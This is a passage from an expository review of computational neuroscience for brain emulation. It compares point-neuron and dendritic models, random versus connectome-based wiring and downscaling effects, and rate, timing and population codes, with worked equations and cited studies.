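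Teeter, Iyer and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types*, tested LIF models on a much larger sample of 645 neurons from the visual cortex of mice. They injected noisy currents into each cell, fitted five models of increasing complexity, and tested them on a new stretch of noise. The scores below are the median share of the variation in spike timing that each model explained at a resolution of 10 ms, relative to how consistently the neuron itself responded to repeats of the same noise.

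| Model | All neurons | Inhibitory | Excitatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LIF | 70.2% | 74.7% | 68.0% |
| LIF with realistic resets and a threshold that rises after spikes | 67.7% | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| LIF with slow currents after each spike | 72.4% | 80.7% | 67.5% |
| Both additions | 75.9% | 83.3% | 72.0% |
| Both, plus a threshold that depends on voltage | 77.6% | 84.1% | 74.8% |

The plain LIF neuron did far better here than in the competition. One likely reason is that Teeter and colleagues used a looser time window, and the cells and stimuli were different too. The LIF model therefore has no single accuracy figure. The more realistic reset rules improved the match to the voltage between spikes but, on their own, made the spike predictions worse. Small differences between the rows call for some caution, because only about 250 of the cells had the recordings needed for the three models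 with reset rules.

Other researchers have extended this approach to more cell types. *Automated High-Throughput Characterization of Single Neurons by Means of Simplified Spiking Models* (Pozzorini, Mensi and colleagues, 2015) fitted a related model with limited data and predicted both the spikes and the voltage between them in several cell types. *From point neurons to biophysically detailed networks* (Herrera, Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute, 2025) fitted generalised LIF models on a large scale to newer recordings that also include each cell's shape and gene activity.

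In almost all of these tests, the electrode injects current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites. A good score therefore shows that a point neuron can turn the current at the cell body into the right spikes, but not that it can predict what that current would be when thousands of synapses are active across the dendrites. Teeter and colleagues acknowledge that treating the cell as a single compartment is especially justified when experimenters both inject current and record at the cell body.

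The competition included one test with a second electrode in a dendrite, 600 to 700 micrometres from the cell body. Gerstner and Naud were surprised that a threshold model won this test too. But the winning model had two extra equations for the dendrite, so it was no longer a point neuron. Another test used a neuron in a living brain, in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. The best model predicted 90.5 per cent of its spike timing. The modellers knew the spikes arriving from a single cell in the retina, so the test involved very little combining of inputs.

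### The same cortex with two kinds of neuron

A more direct way to measure what dendrites contribute is to build the same network with and without them. Billeh, Cai and colleagues did this for the mouse primary visual cortex in *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-Scale Models* (2020). One version used multi-compartment neurons and the other used point neurons, with identical connections between cells. The team compared both versions with recordings from awake mice watching visual stimuli. The two versions performed similarly in their distributions of firing rates, meaning how many cells fired at each rate.

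This is good evidence that point neurons can produce realistic firing rates, but much weaker evidence that dendrites don't matter. Billeh and colleagues tuned the networks to reproduce experimental data, and tuning the synaptic strengths can compensate for a simpler neuron. Two networks can also have the same distribution of firing rates even if different cells respond to a given image or the cells fire at different times. The detailed neurons also had passive dendrites, which conducted voltage but had no voltage-sensitive channels, so neither version could produce the local dendritic spikes that are central to most arguments that dendrites matter.

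Bossard and colleagues argue that whether a model is adequate depends on the quantity it is supposed to explain. A simple model may reproduce the overall activity of a population even if it gets every individual spike wrong, and making single cells realistic does not guarantee that the population's activity will be right. By that standard, point neurons passed the test that Billeh and colleagues set, but a model meant to copy the responses of particular cells would need to pass a harder test.

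### What dendrites can compute

A point neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Real synapses don't combine so simply, because the current through a synapse depends on the local voltage. In a small piece of dendrite with leak conductance g_L, an excitatory synapse with conductance g eventually raises the voltage by

v = gE / (g + g_L),

where E is the synapse's driving voltage, about 70 mV above rest. If g is 1 per cent of g_L, one synapse raises the voltage by 0.69 mV and ten together raise it by 6.4 mV, which is close to the 6.9 mV that simple addition would give. If g is 10 per cent of g_L, one synapse adds 6.4 mV, but ten add only 35 mV instead of 64 mV. The same ten synapses on ten separate branches would interfere with each other much less. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) therefore describes the point neuron as the weak-input limit of the membrane equation.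 A cell can behave like a point under some conditions and not under others.

Dendrites can also amplify inputs. Many contain NMDA receptors, a kind of glutamate receptor that magnesium ions block when the local voltage is low. If several nearby synapses are active together, the voltage rises, the magnesium leaves, and more current flows in. The resulting voltage rise can grow into a spike confined to one branch. Sodium and calcium channels in the dendrites can also produce local spikes. *Neuromorphic Online Clustering and Its Application to Spike Sorting* (2025) gives a simplified account in which several inputs to the same segment of a dendrite trigger a pulse that travels to the cell body, while the same number spread over several segments do not.

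This allows a single cell to detect combinations that a point neuron can't. Imagine a neuron with inputs A and B on one branch and C and D on another. Each branch produces a local spike only if both of its inputs are active, and one local spike is enough to make the cell fire. The cell therefore fires for A with B, or C with D, but not for A with C, or B with D. A point neuron with weights w and threshold θ would need

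w_A + w_B ≥ θ and w_C + w_D ≥ θ, but w_A + w_C < θ and w_B + w_D < θ.

Adding the first two conditions shows that the four weights must total at least 2θ. Adding the last two shows that they must total less than 2θ, so no set of weights will work.

Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel applied this idea to a whole cell in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network* (2003). They built a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and activated dozens of synapses in different arrangements across its dendrites. A simple formula could predict the cell's firing rate:

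rate = g(Σ_k α_k s(Σ_i w_ik x_i)).

The inner sum adds up the inputs x_i to branch k. The function s is S-shaped, so a branch responds weakly to a few inputs, strongly to more, and then levels off. The outer sum combines the branches with weights α_k, and g converts the total into a firing rate. This is the structure of a small two-layer artificial neural network, with each thin branch as a unit in the first layer. The formula predicts average firing rates but not the timing of individual spikes.

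In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020), Albert Gidon, Timothy Zolnik and colleagues reported recordings from the dendrites of pyramidal cells in brain tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. Some dendrites produced unusual calcium spikes, which were largest when the input was just above threshold and became smaller as the input grew stronger.

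A dendrite with this property could compute the logical operation XOR, which means responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. One input would bring the dendrite to the level at which it responds most strongly, while two would overshoot that level. A point neuron can't do this, because if the input weights w_A and w_B each reach a positive threshold θ, their sum must exceed θ. Gidon and colleagues recorded the unusual spikes in real cells but demonstrated XOR in a computer model of the cell. The experiment therefore shows that human dendrites have a suitable mechanism, but not that the brain uses it for XOR.

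In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure how complex a whole neuron is. They took a detailed model of a large pyramidal cell from the rat cortex, fed it many random patterns of synaptic input, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to imitate the cell well. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the model cell, one hidden layer was enough. Most of the extra complexity therefore came from these receptors, which let dendrites amplify nearby inputs.

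The networks imitated a detailed model of a neuron, not a living cell. People often cite the result as showing that one neuron is equivalent to a deep network, but that depends on whether the model has realistic channels and synapses. The number of layers also depends on the type of network. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Aaron Spieler, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues matched the same model cell with an artificial neuron that had fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, compared with millions in the earlier networks. It needed fewer because it had internal variables that decayed slowly, as voltages and calcium levels do in a real cell. The cell's behaviour is still much more complicated than a LIF neuron's, but a modeller could reproduce it without running a deep network for every neuron.

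### Whether a network needs its dendrites

A neuron doesn't necessarily need to compute everything it can. In *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) point out that if a deep network of simple units can match a neuron with dendrites, then dendrites don't allow the brain to compute anything that a large enough network of point neurons couldn't. XOR, for instance, takes only three McCulloch-Pitts neurons.

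This argument is strong for someone who wants to build a general intelligence, because they can add as many point neurons as they need. It is less helpful for an emulation with one model neuron per cell. If a real neuron detects either A and B together or C and D together, a point neuron in its place will get some combinations wrong, whatever its weights. Replacing the cell with a small network would fix this, but the modeller would have to know which synapses share a branch. A table of only the synapse counts for each pair of neurons doesn't contain that information.

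Experiments suggest that inputs in a living brain are sometimes strong and clustered enough to trigger spikes in dendrites. If inputs were usually weak or scattered, dendrites would rarely do anything special, and a point neuron could still be a good stand-in. Spencer Smith, Ikuko Smith and colleagues recorded directly from dendrites in the visual cortex of mice (*Dendritic spikes enhance stimulus selectivity in cortical neurons in vivo*, 2013). Visual stimuli triggered local dendritic spikes, and when the researchers blocked NMDA receptors inside the cell, the voltage at the cell body became less selective for the angle of the stimulus. von Hünerbein and colleagues also cite recordings by Jason Moore and colleagues (2017) from freely behaving animals, in which dendritic spikes were several times more frequent than spikes at the cell body. These experiments don't show how much a whole network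 would lose without dendritic activity.

Recent modelling work suggests that the number of compartments a neuron model needs varies with conditions. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* argues that the number of effectively independent parts in a neuron depends on the state of the surrounding network as well as on the cell's shape. *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026) likewise finds that the role of a neuron's shape depends on the network's operating regime. A modeller therefore can't choose one number of compartments for each type of cell, since the same cell might need only one during quiet activity and many more when its inputs are strong.

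In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2025), Spyridon Chavlis and Panayiota Poirazi arranged the connections of artificial image-recognition networks to resemble dendrites, with each branch receiving only part of the input. These networks matched or outperformed ordinary ones on several tasks with far fewer adjustable parameters. This suggests that dendrites could be an efficient design, although ordinary networks can do the same tasks with more parameters.

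*Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026) gives each neuron three compartments: a cell body, nearby dendrites and distant dendrites. When the network receives examples of a new task, the voltage in the distant dendrites gradually comes to represent the rule linking inputs to outputs, while the synaptic weights stay fixed. The three compartments match the anatomy of large pyramidal cells, but the paper presents the mechanism as a hypothesis. No recording from a living animal has yet shown that the voltage in these distant dendrites represents the details of a task.

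von Hünerbein and colleagues think that the strongest reason for dendrites lies in learning rather than in computation. To improve at a task, a network has to adjust each synapse according to how it contributed to an error, and a point neuron has only one voltage to represent both its activity and any error signal. A neuron with separate compartments can hold both. In one model that they review, input to the cell body pushes its voltage towards the desired response, and synapses on the dendrite change until the dendrite's voltage predicts that response without help. Each synapse needs only information available within its own cell. They conclude that dendrites are necessary for powerful learning of this fully local kind. Their case comes mainly from models, with experiments supporting some of the ingredients, such as the separation between activity in the dendrites and in the cell body. If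 they are right, a network of point neurons could reproduce what a brain does at one moment but would need some other mechanism to learn as the brain does.

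## Wiring the model: fewer synapses, statistical wiring and mapped connectomes

Once modellers have chosen a type of neuron, they have to decide which neurons to connect and how strongly. They can connect neurons at random, using connection densities measured in real tissue. They can use brain scans to estimate how strongly whole regions are linked, and choose the individual connections at random. Or they can copy a connectome, synapse by synapse. Many large models also have far fewer synapses per neuron than a brain, because synapses take up most of the computer's memory.

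### Random wiring at measured densities

The best-known randomly wired model covers the cortex under one square millimetre of surface. Potjans and Diesmann described it in a 2011 preprint, *The cell-type specific connectivity of the local cortical network explains prominent features*, and the journal version followed in 2014. The model has four layers, each with one excitatory and one inhibitory population of leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neurons. It connects neurons at random, using a table of 64 connection probabilities, one for each pairing of source and target population. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network Simulation Software NEST* gives its size as 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, or roughly 3,900 per neuron.

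Potjans and Diesmann drew the 64 probabilities from two kinds of data that partly disagreed. Anatomists had estimated the number of synapses between cell types from the shapes of neurons in cat visual cortex. Other researchers had put electrodes into pairs of cells in slices of rat and cat cortex and counted how often one cell affected the other. If K synapses are scattered at random between populations of N₁ and N₂ neurons, the chance that at least one of them links a given pair is

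C = 1 − (1 − 1/(N₁N₂))^K.

With 1,000 neurons in each population and 100,000 synapses, for example, C is about 9.5 per cent.

Much of the disagreement arose because the electrode experiments tested cells that were close together, where connections are common, while the anatomical data covered a wider area. Potjans and Diesmann assumed that the probability of a connection falls with distance along a bell curve, which let them rescale both sets of data to the size of their model. They also corrected for the tendency of some axons to connect preferentially to inhibitory cells in other layers. Some of the electrode samples were very small. For connections among the inhibitory cells of layer 4, experimenters had tested six pairs and found three connected.

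The neurons in the finished model fire irregularly and without strong synchrony, and the firing rate of each cell type is close to recordings from awake animals. Earlier models had not reproduced these rates, whether they used point neurons or multi-compartment neurons, so Potjans and Diesmann attributed the mismatch to incomplete wiring data rather than oversimplified cells. This fits with Billeh and colleagues' finding that networks with and without dendrites had similar firing rates when their connections were identical.

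The match is weak evidence about individual synapses, though. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) report in *Constructive community race*, a review of the model's use as a computing benchmark, that the model's standard correlation measures stay the same if every synaptic weight is replaced by the average for its type. A theory that tracks only whole populations can also reproduce the average activity and correlations. The model's success therefore supports its 64 probabilities, but many different networks with those probabilities would have done equally well.

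Real cortex is also less random than the model. *The Few, the Strong* (2005) reports that Dmitri Chklovskii and colleagues tested groups of four neighbouring neurons in rat visual cortex and found 931 of 8,050 possible connections, or 11.6 per cent. If connections were independent, about 1.3 per cent of pairs would be connected in both directions, but two-way connections were four times as common. In the mouse, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, both within and between cortical areas. A model that wires cells only by layer and type omits both patterns.

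A stated connection density doesn't fully specify a network, because the rule for drawing random connections can vary. Potjans and Diesmann fixed the total number of synapses between two populations and allowed several synapses between the same two neurons. *Connectivity Concepts in Neuronal Network Modeling* (2021) describes a later version of their model in which a separate random draw determines whether each pair of neurons connects. Other models give every neuron the same number of inputs.

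### Cutting the number of synapses

Downscaling means modelling a circuit with fewer neurons, or fewer synapses per neuron, than the real one has. Suppose that a LIF neuron has K = 1,000 excitatory inputs, that each fires r = 5 times a second at random, and that each incoming spike raises the voltage by J = 0.1 mV. With a membrane time constant τ of 20 ms, and ignoring the threshold, the voltage has

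mean = τKJr and variance = τKJ²r/2.

The mean is 10 mV above rest, and the variance is 0.5 mV², which is a standard deviation of about 0.7 mV.

Suppose the modeller keeps only 100 of the inputs and multiplies each weight by the square root of 10, or about 3.16. The variance stays the same because it depends on the square of the weight, so the tenfold rise in J² cancels the tenfold cut in K. The mean depends on the weight itself, so it falls from 10 mV to 3.16 mV, and the modeller has to add a constant drive worth 6.84 mV to restore it. Multiplying each weight by 10 instead would keep the mean but make the variance ten times too large.

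| Inputs | Weight | Mean voltage | Standard deviation | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 mV | 10 mV | 0.7 mV | none |
| 100 | 0.316 mV (× √10) | 3.2 mV | 0.7 mV | add a constant drive |
| 100 | 1 mV (× 10) | 10 mV | 2.2 mV | remove noise from other inputs |

The square-root rule and the added drive keep the neurons' average firing rate about the same. But the drive is constant, so it can't respond to changes in the network's activity. After the cut, the inhibitory feedback that damps chance rises in activity is only 32 per cent as strong. Correlations between neurons depend on this feedback, so they can change even if every firing rate stays the same.

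Van Albada, Helias and Diesmann (2014), in *Scalability of asynchronous networks is limited by one-to-one mapping between effective connectivity*, worked out when this happens. They describe the strength of the feedback by the effective connectivity, W = SJK, where S is how much a neuron's output changes when its input changes slightly. In the simplest case, a single population of N binary neurons with no delays, the average covariance between two neurons at a time lag Δ is

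c(Δ) = (a/N) × [e^(−(1−W)Δ/τ) / (1 − W) − e^(−Δ/τ)],

where a is the variance of one neuron's activity and τ is now the time constant of the binary neurons. Take an inhibitory population with W = −4 and τ = 10 ms. The first term fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − W), or 2 ms. If the modeller cuts the inputs to a tenth and uses the square-root rule, W becomes −1.26 and the time constant rises to 4.4 ms. The covariance at zero lag also weakens, from −0.80a/N to −0.56a/N.

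Apart from some special cases, van Albada and colleagues showed, the time course of the correlations allows only one value of W. A smaller network can therefore keep its correlations only if it keeps its effective connectivity. The most direct way is to raise the weights in proportion, by a factor of 10 if the inputs fall to a tenth. The variance from inputs inside the network then grows, and the modeller has to compensate by making the external input less noisy. This works only until the external input has no noise left to remove, so the smallest share of inputs that a modeller can keep is

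K_min/K = σ²_int / (σ²_int + σ²_ext),

where σ²_int and σ²_ext are the variances of the input from inside and outside the original network.

In one binary network that van Albada and colleagues studied, the number of inputs could be cut to no less than 73 per cent of the original without changing the average activity or the correlations. In a slightly adjusted version of the Potjans-Diesmann model, where most of the variance comes from inside the network, the limit was about 90 per cent. Even at 90 per cent, the square-root rule changed both the size and the time course of the correlations, while the proportional rule preserved them. Cutting 1,000 inputs to 100 would preserve the correlations only if at least 90 per cent of the original variance came from outside the network. Without external noise, any reduction changes the average activity, the correlations or both.

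Reducing the number of neurons is easier to correct for. If the neurons and their inputs fall by the same factor, and the weights follow the proportional rule, the correlations grow in inverse proportion to the size of the network. A modeller who halves the network can correct for this by halving the correlations it produces. But the limit on inputs still applies, and removing neurons without reducing the inputs to each one makes the remaining neurons share more inputs and fire together more often. Two neurons that each receive 1,000 inputs from a pool of 10,000 cells share about 100 of them, but they share about 500 if the pool shrinks to 2,000 cells.

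Poor scaling can also change the kind of activity a network produces. When van Albada and colleagues enlarged a network of inhibitory LIF neurons from 10,000 to 50,000 cells, large oscillations appeared if they adjusted the weights by the square-root rule but not if they used the proportional rule.

The theory applies to steady, irregular activity with weak synapses, and covers only averages over whole populations. Van Albada and colleagues recommend checking results from a reduced network against one close to its natural size, but they don't conclude that every model has a minimum size. The theory gives a rough way to judge the 86-billion-neuron Fudan model, which has five to ten times fewer synapses per neuron than a brain. If the theory's assumptions held for that model, it could preserve the correlations only if 80 to 90 per cent of the input variance came from outside the modelled network,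 which seems unlikely for a model of the whole brain.

The Potjans-Diesmann model avoids this problem within the square millimetre of cortex it simulates, and Senk and colleagues credit it with removing the uncertainties of earlier downscaled models. But it still replaces synapses from the rest of the brain with random spikes, and van Albada and colleagues point out that any model that does this is downscaled in some sense. Unlike the neighbouring cortex, the random spikes don't respond when the patch becomes more active.

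### Estimating the links between regions from brain scans

One way to extend a full-density model is to represent each brain region by a small patch. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran such a model of 32 vision-related areas of the macaque cortex. Each patch is one square millimetre with natural densities of neurons and synapses, but it represents a much larger area. The whole model has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, or about 5,900 synapses per neuron.

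To model a human brain, researchers need to know how its regions are connected. In living people, they can estimate this with diffusion MRI, which measures the movement of water. Water travels more easily along bundles of nerve fibres than across them, so researchers can use the scans to trace the main bundles between regions. The scans can't show individual synapses or the direction in which signals travel.

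*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* combines such scans with electron microscopy and electrical recordings. The model represents each area of one hemisphere as a layered column covering one square millimetre. It reproduced some features of human spiking activity and of the correlations between regions in functional MRI, but only when the connections between areas were strong enough. The match therefore depends partly on a strength the modellers had to choose, as well as on the map of fibre bundles.

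Since chance determines the individual connections in such models, a simulator can regenerate synapses when it needs them instead of storing them, as CerebroSim does. But the connections are sampled from a statistical description and don't correspond to synapses in anyone's brain. Such a model could at best be a generic human-like brain, not a copy of a particular person's brain.

### What a connectome leaves undetermined

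A connectome replaces these statistics with a map of the actual connections. To make one, researchers preserve a brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The fruit fly's connectome can be written as a table with about 139,000 rows and columns. Each entry gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another, and most entries are zero.

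Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) stress in *Connectomes*, a review of work on the fly, that a synapse count doesn't translate directly into a synaptic weight. Modellers usually assume that more synapses make a stronger connection. Waitzmann, Fritz and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of applying this assumption, using either the absolute number of synapses or their share of the receiving cell's inputs. Ten synapses onto a cell that receives 100 in total and ten onto a cell that receives 1,000 would have equal weights by the first method, but by the second, the connection onto the cell with 100 would be ten times stronger.

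The map may not show whether a connection excites or inhibits. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electron microscopy reveals very little about transmitters, receptors or ion channels. Researchers can train software to predict the transmitter from the images, but the effect also depends on the receptor. For example, glutamate usually excites neurons in the human brain, but Kyllmann and Keesey describe several types of fly neuron that use it to inhibit others. Mistaking inhibition for excitation can make a simulated circuit amplify a response that the real circuit suppresses.

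The fly connectomes also omit electrical synapses, or gap junctions. Eve Marder, who studies small circuits in crabs and lobsters, told The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that a purely chemical map could be missing many parallel pathways. Two neurons connected only by a gap junction appear unconnected in such a map. Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus are developing markers that could make these junctions visible in future maps.

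Two neurons with identical inputs can respond differently if they have different ion channels. One might fire steadily while the other adapts or bursts. The wiring diagram also shows one animal at one moment, so it doesn't show how connections change with experience. Expansion microscopy, described by Zanichelli and colleagues, could provide some of the missing information. It swells the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve synapses, and it can label particular molecules at the same time.

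### Similar rhythms from different parameters

If a connectome doesn't supply these values, modellers can try to find them by adjusting a model until its activity matches the animal's. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed why this may not give a unique answer in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*. They studied the pyloric network, a small circuit in crustaceans whose neurons fire bursts in a fixed order, producing a rhythm that controls part of the stomach. Their model had three cells, one of which represented a group of electrically coupled neurons that sets the pace.

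Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a model circuit with different combinations of synaptic strengths and cell properties. Very different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms, a phenomenon called parameter degeneracy. For instance, a cell that responds more readily can sometimes offset a weaker synapse. A model can therefore match a recording without having the right internal values.

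Degeneracy makes it easier to build a model that produces a working rhythm, because many solutions will do. It makes predicting a drug's effect harder, because that requires the right solution: two models that behave alike under normal conditions may respond differently when a particular channel is blocked. For the same reason, matching a brain's normal activity isn't enough to show that a model is an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

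Prinz and colleagues suggested that real animals might differ considerably in these parameters too. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a large database of models can settle how real circuits are built. Their objection concerns how much animals vary. Even if all crabs are nearly identical, modellers still can't tell from the rhythm alone which of the many working combinations the crabs have.

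### How much wiring can predict

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how much a connectome reveals. In a 2012 debate at Columbia University, Sebastian Seung defended the value of connectomes against J. Anthony Movshon, who doubted that a complete wiring diagram would explain how a brain turns electrical signals into thought and behaviour. In *From the connectome to brain function* (2013), Cori Bargmann and Eve Marder used small invertebrate circuits whose wiring was already known to argue that understanding a circuit also requires knowing how each neuron behaves over time and how neuromodulators alter the circuit. Some neuromodulators, such as neuropeptides, can act on cells that share no synapse with the cell that released them. Bargmann and Marder also noted that parallel circuits make it harder to infer a pathway's role from the diagram.

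More recent experiments have tested, one cell type at a time, how well wiring predicts a neuron's responses. Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, measured the visual responses of 43 types of fly neuron and compared them with predictions from connectomes. Wiring predicted some properties well, including the stimulus orientation a cell prefers. It was surprisingly poor at predicting the size of a cell's receptive field, the part of the visual scene it responds to. The recordings did not support modellers' common assumption that a cell with widely spread branches also has a large receptive field.

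The conference abstract *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics in the fly visual system* (Currier, 2025) covers more than 90 cell types. It reports that cells with similar responses tended to have similar wiring, but cells with similar wiring did not reliably have similar responses. For example, if ten cell types have nearly the same wiring but only two respond alike, those two fit the first pattern, while most pairs chosen for their similar wiring would have different responses. The later journal article covers fewer cell types and its abstract doesn't repeat this comparison, so this result is less secure than the findings on orientation and receptive fields.

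Currier also found that summing a cell's inputs, weighted by synapse count, described its response poorly. This is a problem for point-neuron models that take their weights from synapse counts, because they combine inputs in much the same way. The strongest inputs had more influence than expected, a specific error that modellers can try to correct.

Seung and Srinivas Turaga, who leads a group at Janelia, reply that wiring can be useful without determining everything, because it can rule out so many possibilities that the remaining ones make good predictions. Seung told The Transmitter that connectomes already save researchers from "chasing down dead ends". In 2024 he used wiring alone to predict that certain neurons in the fly's visual system, including three types called Dm3, help the fly recognise shapes. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings from living flies later confirmed the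 predicted function of the Dm3 cells.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024), Turaga's group modeled the fly's motion pathways with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Without a connectome, they would have had to estimate well over a million values. They took the connections from the connectome and assumed that cells of the same type behave alike, so they had to estimate only two properties for each cell type and one synaptic strength for each kind of connection, 734 values in total. They then trained the model to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings of neural activity, and its predictions agreed with results from 26 earlier studies.

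Training 50 copies of the model produced a variety of parameter settings, so degeneracy remained. But the best copies agreed on many features of the activity, and the researchers used the level of agreement to gauge their confidence in each prediction. Models with the full wiring but random parameters correctly predicted whether many cells prefer light or dark, but did badly on the direction of motion. Models trained on the task with only a coarse map of which cell types connect also did badly. The accurate predictions therefore needed both the detailed wiring and some knowledge of what the circuit is for.

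This is strong evidence for Turaga's position, though the fly's visual system is a favourable case. The same small circuit repeats across the eye, so one parameter can serve hundreds of similar cells, and researchers already knew that the circuit detects motion. Most parts of a human brain have no task this simple on which to train a model. The fly model also combined wiring with assumptions about the cells, so its success doesn't contradict Bargmann and Marder's claim that wiring alone is insufficient.

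A model that is right about most cell types is very useful for choosing experiments. An emulation must be more accurate, because errors in individual cells can add up across a network. Clandinin compares current connectome models to a pointillist painting, where the overall picture is clear but a single dot tells you little. Currier expects predictions to improve as modellers add recordings to the wiring, as Turaga is doing. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that maps and recordings from the same animal are exceptionally rare, and they expect researchers to map the wiring of large brains long before they can record from most of the cells. Modellers of those brains will have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure and molecules.

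## Representing information by single spikes, firing rates or populations

Modellers have to decide which features of neural activity a brain simulation must reproduce accurately. If neurons represent information in the exact time of each spike, a model that is off by a few milliseconds is wrong. If they represent it in how often they fire, small timing errors do no harm. If the information is in the joint activity of thousands of cells, errors in single neurons may cancel out, and modellers may not need to simulate single neurons at all.

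### Rate, timing and population codes

In a rate code, the information lies in how many spikes a neuron fires over some period. Edgar Adrian's Nobel lecture, *The Activity of the Nerve Fibres* (1932), describes the classic experiment, in which he and Yngve Zotterman cut down a frog muscle until it contained a single stretch-sensitive organ with one nerve fibre. When they stretched the muscle, the fibre fired spikes of constant size, at about 10 a second at first and 50 or more as the stretch increased. Adrian found much the same in the fibres that carry commands to muscles. Each spike makes a muscle fibre pull for a relatively long time, so successive pulls add up to a smooth contraction, and the exact time of each spike makes little difference.

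In a timing code, information lies in when spikes occur, relative to a stimulus or to the spikes of other cells. This requires neurons with precise timing. In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski tested cortical neurons by injecting the same fluctuating current into a cell 25 times. According to *Philosophy of the Spike* (Brette, 2015), the spikes recurred at the same times to within about a millisecond. In a living cortex, a neuron's responses to a repeated stimulus vary much more, although a large part of the variation comes from the surrounding network rather than the cell itself. The 1995 experiment shows that cortical neurons can spike precisely enough for a timing code, but not that the brain uses one.

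In a population code, the information lies in the joint activity of many neurons. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner trained rhesus monkeys to reach from a central button to one of eight others spread around it in three dimensions. They recorded from 282 cells in the motor cortex, and 224 of them followed a simple rule:

rate = b + k cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction. One cell had a b of 17.4 and a k of 17.3 spikes a second. It fired about 35 times a second when the monkey reached in its preferred direction, 17 times for reaches at right angles to that, and hardly at all for the opposite direction. If this cell fires 26 times a second, the movement is about 60 degrees away from its preferred direction, but a whole cone of movements fits that description.

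To find the actual direction, the researchers drew an arrow for each cell along its preferred direction C_i, with a length equal to the change in its firing rate, r_i − b_i. They reversed the arrow if the change was negative, and added up all the arrows:

P = Σ_i (r_i − b_i) C_i.

The total pointed in very nearly the direction the monkey moved its arm. This population code uses firing rates, but a population can also represent information by the relative timing of its neurons' spikes.

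### Averaging over many neurons

Pooling neurons also reduces noise. Suppose that N neurons represent the same quantity, that the noise in each has variance σ², and that the noise in any two of them has correlation ρ. Their sum then contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides this total by N², so the average has variance

(σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

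The table gives the variance that remains, as a share of a single neuron's.

| Neurons | Independent noise | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.9% | 19% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.0% | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| no limit | 0% | 1% | 10% |

When the noise in neurons has a pairwise correlation of 0.1, averaging a hundred of them reduces it only as much as averaging about nine independent neurons, and adding more barely helps. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, used this limit to address why single neurons are often as sensitive to a faint change as a trained observer. If the brain could average away the noise of many such neurons, the observer should do much better than any one of them. Shared noise would explain why this doesn't happen. Mazurek and Shadlen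 (2002), in *Limits to the temporal fidelity of cortical spike rate signals*, simulated a group of cortical neurons and found that even weak correlation limits how well their average rate can follow a changing signal.

The limit applies to a plain average, and other ways of combining neurons' activity can do better. In the monkey experiment, noise that raised every cell's rate equally would cancel out if the preferred directions were evenly spread, because equal arrows spread evenly in all directions sum to zero. No choice of decoder weights can remove noise that changes the firing rates exactly as a real change in movement would. Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded their cells separately, so they couldn't measure how much noise the cells shared from moment to moment.

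Giving each simulated neuron independent noise can make the population far more reliable than the real one. Cutting the number of synapses can change the correlations between neurons, which can make the simulated population less reliable instead.

### The Neural Engineering Framework and Spaun

The Neural Engineering Framework, which Chris Eliasmith and Charles Anderson developed, turns population coding into a method for building models. The modeller assigns a quantity x to a population and gives each neuron a preferred direction and a response curve a_i(x), much like those in the motor cortex. The population's estimate of x is

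x̂ = Σ_i a_i(x) d_i.

A computer then finds the decoding weights d_i that minimize the average squared error between x̂ and x, with some allowance for noise.

Take two neurons that fire at rates of 50 + 50x and 50 − 50x, where x lies between −1 and 1. Decoding weights of 0.01 and −0.01 recover x exactly, and if both cells fire five extra spikes a second, the error cancels. Doubling the weights gives 2x. No weights can give x², because a weighted sum of two straight lines is another straight line, but a large population with varied, curved responses can approximate it. The weight of the synapse from neuron i to neuron j in the next population is then

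w_ji = g_j (e_j · d_i),

where e_j is the receiving neuron's preferred direction and g_j is its gain, which sets how strongly it responds. The modeller therefore calculates the wiring from the job that the circuit has to do, without a connectome or any training on examples.

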